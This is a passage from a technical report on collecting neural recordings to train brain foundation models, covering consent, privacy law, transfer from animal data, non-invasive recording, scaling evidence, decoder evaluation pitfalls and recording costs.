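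Developers also need to know what the user was doing. During calibration, the user follows prompts to make particular movements, so developers know what the user intends. Ten minutes of calibration a day would be 4 percent of the four daily hours, and ten minutes a week would be only 0.6 percent. According to *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026), a huge part of Neuralink's recordings had no detailed labels and went unused for a long time. Models that learn by predicting the signal itself can use such data. Connecting the data with behavior would also require a log of what was on the screen and what the user did, which raises further privacy problems.

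Epilepsy wards could provide the same number of hours if about 10,000 patients contributed 144 hours each. The patients' electrodes would cover many more parts of the brain, though they would mostly record groups of neurons rather than single neurons. These recordings might be more useful for training a general model than recordings from 1,000 people moving cursors, but hospitals would first have to agree on formats, consent and access.

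### Consent to train a general model

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now combine old clinical datasets with data from commercial devices, and use them for purposes that nobody could have listed on the original consent form. A patient who agreed to an epilepsy study ten years ago, for example, probably didn't imagine that the recording might help train a commercial AI system. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues argue that people have a stronger claim to protection for neural data than for text or images, because it comes from the body and because hospitals and laboratories collected it under strict rules.

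The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the United States, generally requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. But it doesn't count work on existing data as research on people if the researchers can't readily identify anyone in it. A hospital may therefore be able to remove names from old recordings and share them without asking the patients again. Since 2019, consent forms have had to say whether this could happen.

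Removing names protects patients less in brain recordings than in many other kinds of data. The position of a patient's electrodes is unusual enough to help identify them, especially when combined with their diagnosis and hospital. Withdrawing is also harder once a model has been trained on a patient's recording, because deleting the recording doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The developer would have to train the model again without it.

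Asking every patient for new consent would solve part of the problem, but some patients have died or moved, so requiring it would shrink an already small supply of recordings and perhaps make it less representative. Hanley and colleagues suggest relying less on ownership and copyright, which dominate arguments about text, and more on stewardship and collective governance. This would give patients a say in how others use a shared dataset, even when they can't approve each use.

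Non-invasive data raises the same issue. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) describes BrainLM, a model trained on nearly 80,000 fMRI recordings from UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project. Both projects began recruiting volunteers years before such models existed.

### Privacy laws and company control

Several US states now include neural data in their privacy laws. Colorado's amendment took effect in August 2024, California's in January 2025, Montana's in October 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, but that category covers neural data only when someone uses or intends to use it for identification. California instead lets consumers limit what companies do with sensitive information.

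These laws give little protection to most of the people in this section, because California and Colorado exempt much of the data that hospitals and clinical trials collect, which health-privacy and research rules already cover. Whether a model can be trained on trial participants' data therefore depends mainly on what the consent form allows. The laws matter more for consumer headsets, and perhaps for implants once companies can sell them.

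Chile has gone further, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset company, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi. The company had kept the data for research, and the court held that this required consent specifically for research.

Implant companies have a commercial reason to keep their users' recordings to themselves. *Models to Markets*, an industry newsletter, argues that these companies now control access to neural data and can profit from exclusive access. Synchron is working with the chipmaker Nvidia on a model that learns from its implants' recordings, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*. An outside group building a human-like model would need either data from one of these companies or its own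 volunteers.

Neuralink plans to pool data across participants and is considering federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes. The raw recordings can then stay on the device. This would reduce the privacy risk but leave outside researchers without a shared dataset to study.

People with brain implants may find it hard to refuse to share their recordings. Someone who speaks or works through an implant depends on its manufacturer for repairs and software updates, and might accept broad data terms to keep them. A fairer arrangement would let users keep their recordings out of general AI training without losing any function of the device.

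## Substituting animal recordings for human ones

Hospitals and implant companies record few individual human neurons, mostly in brain areas where patients need electrodes, while animal laboratories have recorded millions of neurons. OmniMouse alone used recordings of over 2.3 million mouse neurons, and *CAPT* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gathered nine more datasets with 676,424 neurons from mice, zebrafish and worms. If a model could learn most of what it needs from animal recordings, developers would need human recordings only for the rest.

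Early vision is a good candidate for transfer, because the visual cortex of many mammals picks out edges and motion. Mineault and colleagues hope that an ideal core would capture "a kind of average sensory system" and work in other species. Researchers have also built digital twins of hearing in rats and ferrets, and of the sense of limb position in macaques. Arm control is another candidate, since monkeys and people reach in similar ways. A model might also learn general statistics of brain activity from animals, such as how quickly the activity changes and how neurons vary together.

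A model can't learn language from animal recordings, because they contain none. Monkey recordings also don't show anyone working through an argument in words or deciding whether to keep a promise. Monkeys recognize faces and live in hierarchies, so they may share some foundations of human social life. But people who want brain data for AI safety are largely interested in human reasoning and values, which are the hardest things to learn from monkey recordings.

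### From monkey reaching to human handwriting

Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models*, tested whether monkey recordings help with a human task. Their decoder, POSSM, reads individual spikes as POYO does, but processes them in 50-millisecond chunks and carries a memory from one chunk to the next. They pretrained it on 140 sessions from at most seven monkeys, which reached for targets or steered through mazes. The recordings contained over 150 million spikes from 24,504 units, where a unit is one neuron or the combined spikes at one electrode.

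They then fine-tuned the whole network on recordings from one person, who had two electrode arrays in motor cortex and imagined writing characters and drawing lines. The decoder had to identify the character or line from 1.6 seconds of activity. Each of the nine sessions used for evaluation had ten trials of each character, so the person supplied less than two and a half minutes of data per character.

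The table compares networks trained only on this person's recordings with networks pretrained on monkey recordings. S4D, Mamba and GRU are three designs for the networks' running memory.

| Network | Accuracy, human data only | Accuracy after monkey pretraining | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSSM with S4D | 92.11% | 97.73% | 71% |
| POSSM with Mamba | 92.95% | 97.61% | 66% |
| POSSM with GRU | 95.82% | 97.25% | 34% |
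| POYO | 94.86% | 95.82% | 19% |

All four improved, but the largest gains came partly from low starting accuracy. An ordinary S4D network with no monkey data reached 95.46 percent, well above POSSM with S4D trained on the same person. The gain between the best networks in each column is about two percentage points, and accuracy varied by about three points between sessions.

The pretrained networks were probably also much larger. Ryoo and colleagues say they used the same architecture for handwriting as for reaching. For reaching, the pretrained networks had 4.5 to 9 million parameters, while those trained on single sessions had 0.4 to 0.7 million. Their main comparison also has no network pretrained on unrelated recordings, so it can't show whether the monkeys' movements mattered or whether any large set of spikes would have worked as well. The result is encouraging for hand and arm movements,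 but it comes from one person and one task.

### Other tests across species

Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023), in *From monkeys to humans*, tried to predict the muscle activity that a paralyzed man intended to produce. They could not train a decoder on his own muscles, so they used recordings from monkeys that pushed with the wrist in eight directions. The man attempted the same pushes.

They tried two methods. The first trained a decoder to predict a monkey's muscle activity from the man's brain activity during matching pushes. The second trained a decoder entirely on a monkey, then transformed the man's brain activity to resemble the monkey's before giving it to the decoder. Both predicted accurately, but the first was consistently better. On one pair of monkeys, the first method explained 64 percent of the variance in muscle activity, compared with 77 percent for a decoder that used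 the monkey's own brain activity.

The second method reduces each brain's activity to 13 patterns and finds the combinations that match best between the two brains over time. Rizzoglio and colleagues needed only 72 short trials from the man, totaling less than two minutes. But they had to pair each of his pushes with a monkey's push in the same direction, and monkeys do nothing that could be paired with a person's thoughts while writing a letter.

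Monkey recordings may help a network decode human speech even when the monkeys were doing unrelated tasks. In *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) pretrained one network on about 98 hours of human recordings and another on those plus 269 hours from monkeys doing motor tasks. They then fine-tuned both to decode speech from two people with implants. The network with monkey data did best on imagined speech, for which the whole dataset had only 500 sentences from one person and 712 from the other.

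The network can't have learned anything about words from the monkey recordings. Zhang and colleagues used only recordings from Utah arrays, partly so that the network would learn to cope with differences in how the arrays were placed. Some of what transferred may therefore be about the electrodes rather than the brain. Their main result was a word error rate of 10.22 percent, down from 24.69 percent for an earlier system. But they also changed the network and the language model attached to it, so this drop doesn't measure how much the monkey recordings helped.

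Training across more distant species and tasks has brought smaller gains. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (Mao, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a model on recordings of monkeys reaching, then trained it further on both those recordings and recordings of mice looking at pictures. With full fine-tuning, the model identified natural scenes with 94.62 percent accuracy, compared with 94.12 percent for a model trained only on mice. It did slightly worse on the orientation of striped patterns, at 99.69 percent compared with 100 percent. These scores come from four test sessions, and the scene scores varied by nearly three points between sessions, so the results could easily reflect no transfer.

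Xu and colleagues trained a network on recordings from eight mice in a maze, then froze it. They fitted only the embeddings for new neurons and sessions, and used the network to forecast neural activity in zebrafish and worms. It did better than the other models they tested, although its lead was generally smaller than on the original mouse data. POYO+, one of those other models, decoded worm behavior much better when pretrained on worms than on mice.

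The embeddings also helped to identify the same type of neuron in two worm datasets. When a new network was trained on each dataset instead, identification fell to chance. Any frozen network used for both datasets might give them a common set of coordinates, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that worms and mice share a neural code.

### How closely the brains match

Macaques and people both have visual areas V1, V2 and V4, and the motion area MT. The correspondence is weaker further along the visual pathway. The human cortex has about ten times the surface area of a macaque's, but human V1 is only about twice as large, so most of the additional cortex lies elsewhere. People who learn to read also develop a region that responds to written words, which an untrained macaque would not be expected to have.

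*Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compares artificial networks trained with different learning rules to human fMRI and macaque electrode recordings. It tests whether pairs of pictures that produce similar activity in a network also produce similar activity in the brain. The correlations in V1 and V2 were 0.15 to 0.30 for macaques but only 0.01 to 0.08 for people, probably because fMRI data are noisier. Even in V1, the networks' ranking was only partly the same in both species, and a network with random weights scored highest for people but not for macaques.

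The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two species saw different pictures. The people saw photographs of objects, while the macaques saw textures during the V1 and V2 recordings and a different set of objects during recordings from higher areas. Some of the apparent difference between species may therefore come from the pictures. A better test would be to show both species the same pictures and record single neurons in both.

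Mice are easier to record than macaques but much less like people. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the human number, and mice lack the small central patch of the retina that gives people sharp vision. Human cortical neurons also tend to have longer and more elaborate branches than those of mice.

The basic cell types correspond better. In *Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons*, Schwider and Ramezani (2026) trained a network to identify four types of inhibitory neuron, all found in both mice and humans, from their electrical behavior. They had 3,699 mouse cells but only 506 human ones, and pretraining on the mouse cells improved the network's classification of the human cells.

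*Language as the Interface* (2026) describes a model that links a cell's electrical behavior to the genes it uses. When trained on mice and tested on human inhibitory neurons, it kept 47 percent of the correlation that a model achieves within one species. The reverse transfer kept 63 percent, even though the human training set was six times smaller. This suggests that variation among the human recordings, which come from surgical tissue, limited the result more than the difference between species. These tests used single cells in a dish, so they don't show that networks of those cells behave alike in a living brain.

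### From macaque neurons to human brain scans

Developers could try to combine detailed animal recordings with human data that doesn't require surgery. They would train a visual core on recordings from macaque neurons, replace the macaque readouts with new ones that predict fMRI signals, and fine-tune the model on fMRI scans of people viewing pictures. The model would learn how individual neurons behave from the macaque data, and fine-tuning would correct it where humans differ.

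The correction is the weak step because many different arrangements of neurons can produce the same measurement. A scan measures small blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and even a very fine one over tens of thousands.

Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to vertical edges with a strength of 10 and ignore horizontal ones, while the other half do the reverse. The average response to either kind of edge is 5. If every neuron instead responded to both kinds with a strength of 5, the average would be the same. The neurons' responses distinguish the two kinds of edge only in the first case, but the scanner gives the same reading in both cases. Repeating the scan would only measure that average more precisely.

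Real voxels are less evenly mixed, so comparing many of them rules out some models. Pretraining on macaques also gives the developer a reason to prefer the first arrangement, because macaque V1 contains neurons that respond selectively to edges at particular angles, and it is reasonable to guess that human V1 does too. But in areas where the two species differ more, the model could keep macaque-like neurons and still fit the human scans perfectly. Scans are also too slow to correct the timing of activity within a movement.

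Developers could test the model on recordings of single human neurons that weren't used to train it. Testing would require far fewer recordings than training, but the recordings would have to come from the same brain area and from people doing the same task. Hospitals seldom place electrodes in early visual cortex, where the macaque core is most likely to be right.

### Limits on recording from primates

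Researchers use monkeys for this work because monkeys are closely related to humans, have similar brain structures and can learn to reach and grasp on command, according to *Non-human primate models and systems for gait and neurophysiological analysis*. Their closeness to humans is also a reason to object to the experiments. The monkeys in Rizzoglio and colleagues' study had electrodes implanted in the brain and arm, and they couldn't consent or withdraw, unlike the man in the same study. They worked for drinks while sitting in a chair with one hand secured in a box.

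Chimpanzees are even closer to humans, but they are no longer available for such research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in 2013 that it was ending its chimpanzee research, and it expects to start moving its last chimpanzees to a sanctuary in early 2027, according to FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026).

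Monkeys may become harder to obtain too. American laboratories hold more than 100,000 and import over 20,000 a year, according to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in an interview covered in CBS News' *RFK Jr. says he'll work with federal agencies*. Kennedy wants to end all federally funded animal testing but has given few details. A bill described in Fierce Biotech's *Bipartisan PRIMATE Act aims to ban monkey imports to US* would stop nearly all of the imports. The share of Americans who find animal testing morally acceptable has also fallen, from 65 percent in 2001 to 47 percent, according to polls cited in *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam* (Christensen, 2026).

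Most of this pressure concerns drug testing and disease research, which use far more animals than brain recording does. Modelers are limited more by the narrow range of behavior in the recordings. POSSM's 140 sessions, recorded from a handful of monkeys, all involved reaching. Training a monkey on a new task often takes months, so adding tasks costs much more than adding hours of recording.

### When animal data saves human hours

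Animal pretraining saves human recording time if a model then needs fewer human hours to reach the same score. For example, if a decoder needed 25 human hours to reach 90 percent accuracy, but only 10 after pretraining on monkey recordings, the pretraining would save 15 human hours, regardless of how many monkey hours it used. Ryoo and colleagues compared the networks' handwriting scores at only one amount of human data, so this saving can't be calculated from their results.

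For a model of one brain area, animal recordings can save many hours of human recording if the area has a close counterpart in macaques and both species can do the same task. V1 and the arm area of motor cortex are the best candidates. Macaque recordings could train most of the model's core, leaving human recordings to fit the readouts and check the result. The projections of about 3 hours for V1 and 26 for V4 come from macaques, so they suggest roughly how much animal recording is needed but don't measure how much human recording would still be required. Some calibration on human recordings will always be necessary, since even the models that Andre and colleagues tested needed calibration for new mice doing a familiar task.

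For a general model of human cognition, animal data reduces only the human recording needed for early perception and movement. If that recording made up 20 percent of a 100,000-hour project, replacing all of it with animal data would still leave 80,000 human hours for language, reasoning and social life. Developers should therefore estimate those hours separately rather than apply the reduction from a motor-cortex study to the total.

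For a model of one individual, animal data might shorten the calibration of the visual and motor parts, but it can't replace any of the hours of recording needed to capture that person's memories, opinions and habits.

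## Using recordings made from outside the skull

Animal recordings can't supply the hours of language, reasoning and social life that a general model needs, and few people have electrodes in their brains. EEG, MEG and fMRI need no surgery, so researchers can record healthy volunteers doing almost any task they can do while keeping fairly still. EEG and MEG also cover the whole brain, as *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) points out, while implanted electrodes cover only small areas. However, all three methods measure neurons only in large groups and from a distance.

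### What gets lost on the way out of the head

An active neuron drives tiny electric currents through the tissue around it. EEG electrodes pick up the voltages these currents produce on the scalp, but one neuron's voltage is far too small to detect. The electrodes can detect a signal only when a great many neighboring neurons are active together and their currents point the same way. The skull conducts electricity poorly, which spreads the currents sideways. The signal from each patch of cortex therefore reaches many electrodes and mixes with signals from other patches.

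MEG measures the magnetic fields produced by the same currents that EEG detects. The skull barely distorts magnetic fields, so MEG blurs the signal less than EEG does. But each sensor still sums signals from very many neurons, and MEG largely misses currents that run perpendicular to the scalp.

fMRI locates activity to within a few millimeters, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which are slow. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, trained decoders to work out what picture a person was seeing. Simple decoders did best 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared with EEG and 380 milliseconds after it with MEG, but only after about 5 seconds with fMRI. Someone talking at a normal pace says about a dozen words in 5 seconds, and the blood responses to all of them overlap.

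Averaging reduces noise but doesn't undo this blurring. Suppose a picture causes a response of 1 microvolt at an electrode, and unrelated activity adds random fluctuations of 10 microvolts. Averaging over repeated showings divides the noise by the square root of their number, so 100 showings reduce it to 1 microvolt and 10,000 to 0.1. But suppose two groups of neurons on facing sides of a fold in the cortex produce equal and opposite voltages at the electrode. The electrode reads zero whether both groups are active or neither is, and averaging over 10,000 showings can't distinguish the two cases. Similarly, two different arrangements of neurons gave the same reading in the fMRI voxel described earlier.

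Longer recording works much like averaging. A model trained on enough noisy examples learns the typical response to each kind of event, even if no event repeats exactly. Noise therefore increases the hours of recording needed, but more recording won't reveal differences that the sensors can't detect.

### Decoding images from more and more data

Banville and colleagues combined eight public datasets, in which 84 people saw pictures 2.3 million times over 498 hours. An existing vision model described each picture as a list of numbers, and they trained decoders to predict those numbers from brain activity. The score was the correlation between the decoder's numbers and the vision model's, using brain activity from a single viewing. The table includes fMRI at two magnet strengths, 3 and 7 tesla.

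| Method | Score of a simple linear decoder, similar number of pictures | Improvement from deep learning | Viewings needed to reach a score of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-tesla fMRI | 0.238 | 1.2 times | 57 |
| 3-tesla fMRI | 0.075 to 0.126 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 123 to 522 |
| MEG | 0.057 | 1.5 times | 2,300 |
| EEG | 0.018 to 0.033 | 1.9 to 2.4 times | 4,900 to 5,000 |

fMRI loses some of its lead when one counts hours instead of viewings. One fMRI experiment showed a picture every 10 seconds to give the blood response time to develop, or 360 an hour. One EEG experiment showed ten a second, or 36,000 an hour. For the same recording time, MEG and two of the three EEG datasets gave better results than two of the three 3-tesla datasets. The 7-tesla scanner was still the best by a wide margin.

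Scores rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of recording time, and no method reached a plateau. The gain per doubling was about 1.7 times as large for 7-tesla fMRI as for EEG. Antonello and colleagues had reported a similar log-linear pattern in 2023 for models that predict fMRI responses to language. But even the best correlation, 0.372 with 7-tesla fMRI, corresponds to only about 14 percent of the variance in the picture's description. Repeating the test pictures and averaging the results helped, but the benefit of each extra repeat shrank quickly. Averaging is also of little use for recording a train of thought, which a person can't repeat exactly.

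### Pretraining on thousands of hours of EEG

EEG has more hours of recording available for pretraining than any other non-invasive method. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes ten networks of 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters, pretrained to fill in hidden stretches of EEG. The largest of its three collections has 79,910 hours from 505 datasets. Fine-tuning then adapted each network to 23 classification tasks, such as recognizing sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements.

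Few of those hours record people thinking about anything in particular. About 28,600 hours come from patients in intensive care after cardiac arrest, many of them in a coma, and another 22,200 come from the archive of Temple University Hospital. Together these make up nearly two-thirds of the collection.

Several other groups have measured how performance changes with the amount of pretraining. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same network six times, on 600 to 30,000 hours. *BrainRVQ* (2026) reports results for 1,000 to 9,000 hours. The table gives the changes in points on a scale of 0 to 100, but the studies used different scores and tasks.

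| Study and test | Hours of pretraining | Change in score | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, same people in fine-tuning and test | 600 to 30,000 | +6.7 | 1.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, new people in the test | 600 to 30,000 | +4.2 | 0.7 |
| *BrainRVQ*, mental workload | 1,000 to 9,000 | +5.2 | 1.6 |
| *LaBraM at Scale*, 46 million parameters | 5,000 to 24,800 | +2.2 | 0.9 |
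| *LaBraM at Scale*, 46 million parameters | 24,800 to 49,600 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| *LaBraM at Scale*, 5.8 million parameters | 16,000 to 79,900 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

Most groups saw steady gains up to about 10,000 hours of recordings. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeBrain*, found that scores on three datasets kept rising as the training data grew from 1,000 to 9,000 hours. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) also reports improvement up to about 11,000 hours, but the gains shrank as the data grew.

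The declines in *LaBraM at Scale* suggest that a network of a given size can use only so much data. Its fitted curve puts the best amount at

hours = 22,100 × (parameters ÷ 5.8 million)^0.292

This gives about 22,000 hours for the smallest network and 40,000 for the next size up. The fit is weak evidence because it rests on 12 scores from two sizes of network and was constrained to put the second peak between 24,800 and 49,600 hours. All the networks also trained for the same number of passes over their data, so those with more data trained for longer, and long training can itself make a network worse. In one run, the pretraining loss kept falling while accuracy on the tasks fell from 59.1 to 57.1 percent. Extending the formula to a million hours would require a network of 2.7 trillion parameters, which is much too far from the data to take seriously.

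The variety of the recordings may matter more than their length. A small network trained on about 5,000 hours drawn from a collection of 521 datasets reached 54.5 percent accuracy, compared with 52.9 percent for one trained on 25,067 hours from nine datasets. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *OmniEEG-Bench* that models pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher.

The evidence on network size is less consistent. Lu and colleagues found that larger models ranked higher, but Chen and colleagues found no consistent relationship among 30 pretrained models. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) ranks EEGNet, a network with 2,000 parameters and no pretraining, second across 13 datasets. The networks in these comparisons also differ in design and data, however. *PRiSE-EEG* (2026) compares five sizes of a single design and reports smooth gains, although doubling the parameters added less than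 one percentage point of accuracy on either of the two tasks with fitted curves.

Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for labeled recordings. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on 2 percent of the labeled data, the pretrained versions beat the same networks trained from scratch by only 0.4 percentage points on average. With all the labeled data, the lead was 8.2 points.

### More people or more hours per person

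Banville and colleagues found that the amount of recording per person mattered most. Adding people to the training data helped little and sometimes lowered the scores. In the EEG dataset with the most people, going from 24 to 48 people raised the correlation by 0.004, which could easily be due to chance. But each person in that dataset contributed less than an hour, while the four people in the 7-tesla dataset contributed 40 hours each.

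Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, seem to have found the opposite. They took three EEG datasets with more than 1,000 people each and separately varied the number of people and the number of short segments per person. For detecting abnormal EEG and diagnosing dementia, adding people helped a great deal, while adding segments from the same people hardly helped.

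The two results probably differ mainly because Banville and colleagues tested their decoders on the people who had supplied the training data, while Bomatter and Gouk tested their models on new people. A decoder tested on the same person it was trained on can learn how that person's cortex folds and how their brain responds to pictures, and it learns these more precisely with more hours of recordings from that person. Bomatter and Gouk's models had to learn what different brains have in common.

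A formula from learning theory, which Bomatter and Gouk use to interpret their results, shows why the number of people matters in the second case. With n people and m segments from each, the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks roughly in proportion to

1 ÷ √n + 1 ÷ √(m × n)

With 10,000 segments in total, the sum is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 if they come from 25 people and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 if they come from 400. Recording more segments per person shrinks only the second term, which is already small. The formula leaves out constants, and the first term matters much less if people hardly differ on the task.

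The value of longer recordings also depends on the task. A diagnosis gives one label per person, so another hour from the same patient doesn't show the model a new case of dementia. A sleeper goes through several stages in a night and provides hundreds of labeled examples. In Bomatter and Gouk's sleep experiment, a model trained on long recordings from 25 people did as well as one trained on two and a half minutes from each of 400 people.

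*Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks, across four datasets, on people who were not in the training data. For one network, using many people or fewer people with more segments each usually made little difference when the total amount of data was the same. The exception was imagined movement with very little data, where 5 people with 72 segments each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each.

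They nevertheless recommend recruiting more people first, because in most of their experiments extra recording per person stopped helping once there were enough people. About two minutes per person was enough for imagined movement, and about one night for sleep. But these thresholds come from datasets of limited size. In the Temple University dataset, each person had only 2.4 minutes of usable EEG, so the experiment couldn't test what hours of recording would add. The fitted curves are also unreliable for predicting results on much larger datasets. In 11 of the 20 fits, the error would fall to zero with unlimited data, which is implausible for signals this noisy.

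| Study | Task | People in the test | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banville and colleagues | Identifying pictures | Same as in training | More hours per person |
| Bomatter and Gouk | Abnormal EEG and dementia | New | More people |
| Bomatter and Gouk | Sleep stages | New | More data of either kind |
| Mauricio and colleagues, equal amounts of data | Abnormal EEG, sleep stages, imagined movement | New | Little difference, except in one small dataset |

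These results support the earlier point that a general model needs many subjects, while a model of one individual needs long recordings of that person. Bomatter and Gouk saw large improvements in going from 25 people to several hundred, but expected that recruiting another 1,600 would add only about one percentage point. A reasonable plan for a general model would be to record several hundred people, then record some of them for much longer. Nobody has tested this plan on reasoning or conversation, where people may differ more than they do in sleep.

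Many MEG datasets for speech decoding contain short recordings of many people, but *LibriBrain100* (2026) includes about 80 hours from one person listening to speech, mostly Sherlock Holmes stories. Work is under way to test whether a decoder trained on that person can adapt to others with little data. *LibriBrain100* argues that data from one person improve results fastest. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) cites an earlier study of word decoding in 723 people that supports this argument, since accuracy rose with the amount of data per person.

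### How decoders can look better than they are

Results for speech can sound more impressive than they are, because picking what someone said from a list is much easier than transcribing it. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), one person read aloud for 175 hours while wearing EEG electrodes. The decoder picked the correct segment out of 512 candidates 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the candidates differ in rhythm or in where the pauses fall, the decoder doesn't have to recognize a single word.

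Reading aloud also moves the jaw, tongue and face, and scalp electrodes pick up the electrical signals from those muscles. Eye movements and blinks produce signals too, often with voltages much larger than the brain's. All these signals can be closely related to the task, so a decoder may rely on them while appearing to decode brain activity. Researchers can check by training a second decoder only on sensors near the eyes and muscles. If it does nearly as well, the first decoder's performance is weak evidence that it uses brain activity. They can also check where and when the useful signal arises. Banville and colleagues, for instance, confirmed that responses to pictures were strongest at the back of the head, over the visual cortex.

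Even a real brain signal may not be the one the researchers wanted. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* describes another experiment, in which one person silently read words from a vocabulary of five. The decoders identified the word correctly 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The useful signal came from visual cortex about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, which suggests that the decoders mainly detected the brain's response to what the word looked like. Results are markedly worse for inner speech, where there is no picture or sound to help the decoder.

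Another problem is that when a decoder produces fluent text or clear images, much of the output can come from a generative model rather than the recording. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a decoder that estimates the meaning of a whole sentence from MEG and then generates text with that meaning. Meaning suits these sensors better than the fine detail of speech sounds, because it changes slowly and involves large areas of cortex. But the exact wording comes largely from the text generator. *MindVoice* (2026) similarly uses pretrained models to turn EEG and MEG into intelligible speech. Lost detail is easier to see in images. According to *Brain decoding* (2023), pictures generated from MEG preserved simple visual features less well than those generated from 7-tesla fMRI.

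The best test of how much a decoder relies on the brain recording is to give it random noise, or a recording from the wrong moment, and score its output the same way. Suppose it gets 30 percent of words right with the real recording and 27 percent with noise. The recording then contributes only 3 percentage points, and the other 27 come from common words and plausible guesses. Some evaluations also give the decoder the correct previous words before it predicts the next one. This raises the score with noise too, because a language model can often guess the next word of a sentence.

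Leakage, where information about the test gets into the training data, is harder to notice. If researchers cut one long recording into segments and randomly split them between training and test, a decoder can recognize the person or the hour from slow changes in the signal. Banville and colleagues guarded against a different kind of leakage by removing training pictures that shared a category with the test pictures, so their decoders couldn't succeed just by learning those categories.

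Pretraining makes leakage more likely because the collections are so large. Many models are pretrained on the Temple University archive, which includes a common test set for detecting abnormal EEG. Chen and colleagues therefore left out results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. *LaBraM at Scale* excluded some test subjects from pretraining, but some overlap remains. It also chose some training settings by their scores on the test data. Both problems probably inflate its headline accuracy, although the overlap does less harm because the pretraining recordings had no labels.

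### Recording millions of people

The best argument for recording from outside the skull is that it could reach far more people than surgery. If a million people wore an EEG headset for one hour a week, they would produce 52 million hours a year. That is about 650 times the largest collection in *LaBraM at Scale*, and 36 times what 1,000 implant users would record in a year at four hours a day. The recordings could also include ordinary work and conversation, which hospital archives mostly lack. But home headsets usually have fewer electrodes and their wearers move more, so an average hour of recording would be noisier than one from a laboratory.

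The benefit might still be modest. Going from 30,000 hours to 52 million is almost 11 doublings. If the gains that Chen and colleagues measured continued over that whole range, accuracy on their tests would rise by 8 to 13 points. It could rise by less if larger datasets brought the declines that *LaBraM at Scale* reports, or by more if the new recordings were much more varied.

Implant makers argue that the sensors are the real limit. According to Paradromics' *Why AI can't overcome low-resolution BCI data* (2026), a better algorithm can improve a system limited by its model, but not one limited by the information its sensors capture. It compares electrodes on the brain's surface to microphones in a stadium's parking lot, which pick up the crowd's roar but no conversations, however many microphones there are. Paradromics sells electrodes that go inside the brain, so it has a financial interest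 in this argument. The argument is about electrodes on the brain's surface and in blood vessels, but it should apply even more strongly to EEG, whose electrodes are farther from the neurons.

The physics supports Paradromics on single neurons. But by the company's own definition, the models have at least partly limited EEG decoding, since deep learning roughly doubled the scores that Banville and colleagues got from the same recordings. Paradromics is also concerned with a device that must work out what one person wants to say at a particular moment, whereas a modeler can combine thousands of hours of recordings and needs only the patterns that recur in them.

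Some of those patterns are useful for a model of human cognition. EEG and MEG can show the order in which large brain areas respond, and fMRI can show which areas take part in tasks no animal can do. A model that gets these wrong is not working like a human brain, so the recordings can rule out many candidate models. Developers who need to know what individual neurons do will still have to record those neurons in patients or animals, and use recordings from outside the skull to check how the parts of the brain work together in healthy people.

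## Pricing an hour of recording

An hour of recording from a mouse's visual cortex can cost $20 or $2 million, depending on what the price includes. The lower figure covers only time on a microscope, while the higher one comes from dividing a large research contract by the hours in its best-known dataset. The price that matters for planning a larger project is what a developer would pay for the next hour, and neither figure measures that.

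### Budgets and outputs of large projects

The funding figures in this table are amounts that funders announced, so they may differ from what each project finally spent.

| Project | Announced funding | Years | Subjects | Recording | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS | $100 million for three teams | 2016–2025 | 1 mouse in the main dataset | About 10 hours of calcium imaging | 76,000 recorded cells; wiring of 200,000 cells |
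| International Brain Laboratory map | £10 million at launch | 2017–2025 | 139 mice | More than 800,000 neuron-hours with electrodes | More than 600,000 neurons in 279 regions |
| Allen Institute's first calcium imaging survey | | From 2016 | 243 mice | | Nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas |
| Enigma Project | | Under way | | | Models of about 1 billion parameters |
| Human Connectome Project, young adults | $40 million | From 2010 | About 1,100 people | About 2 hours of fMRI each | Brain scans during rest and simple tasks |
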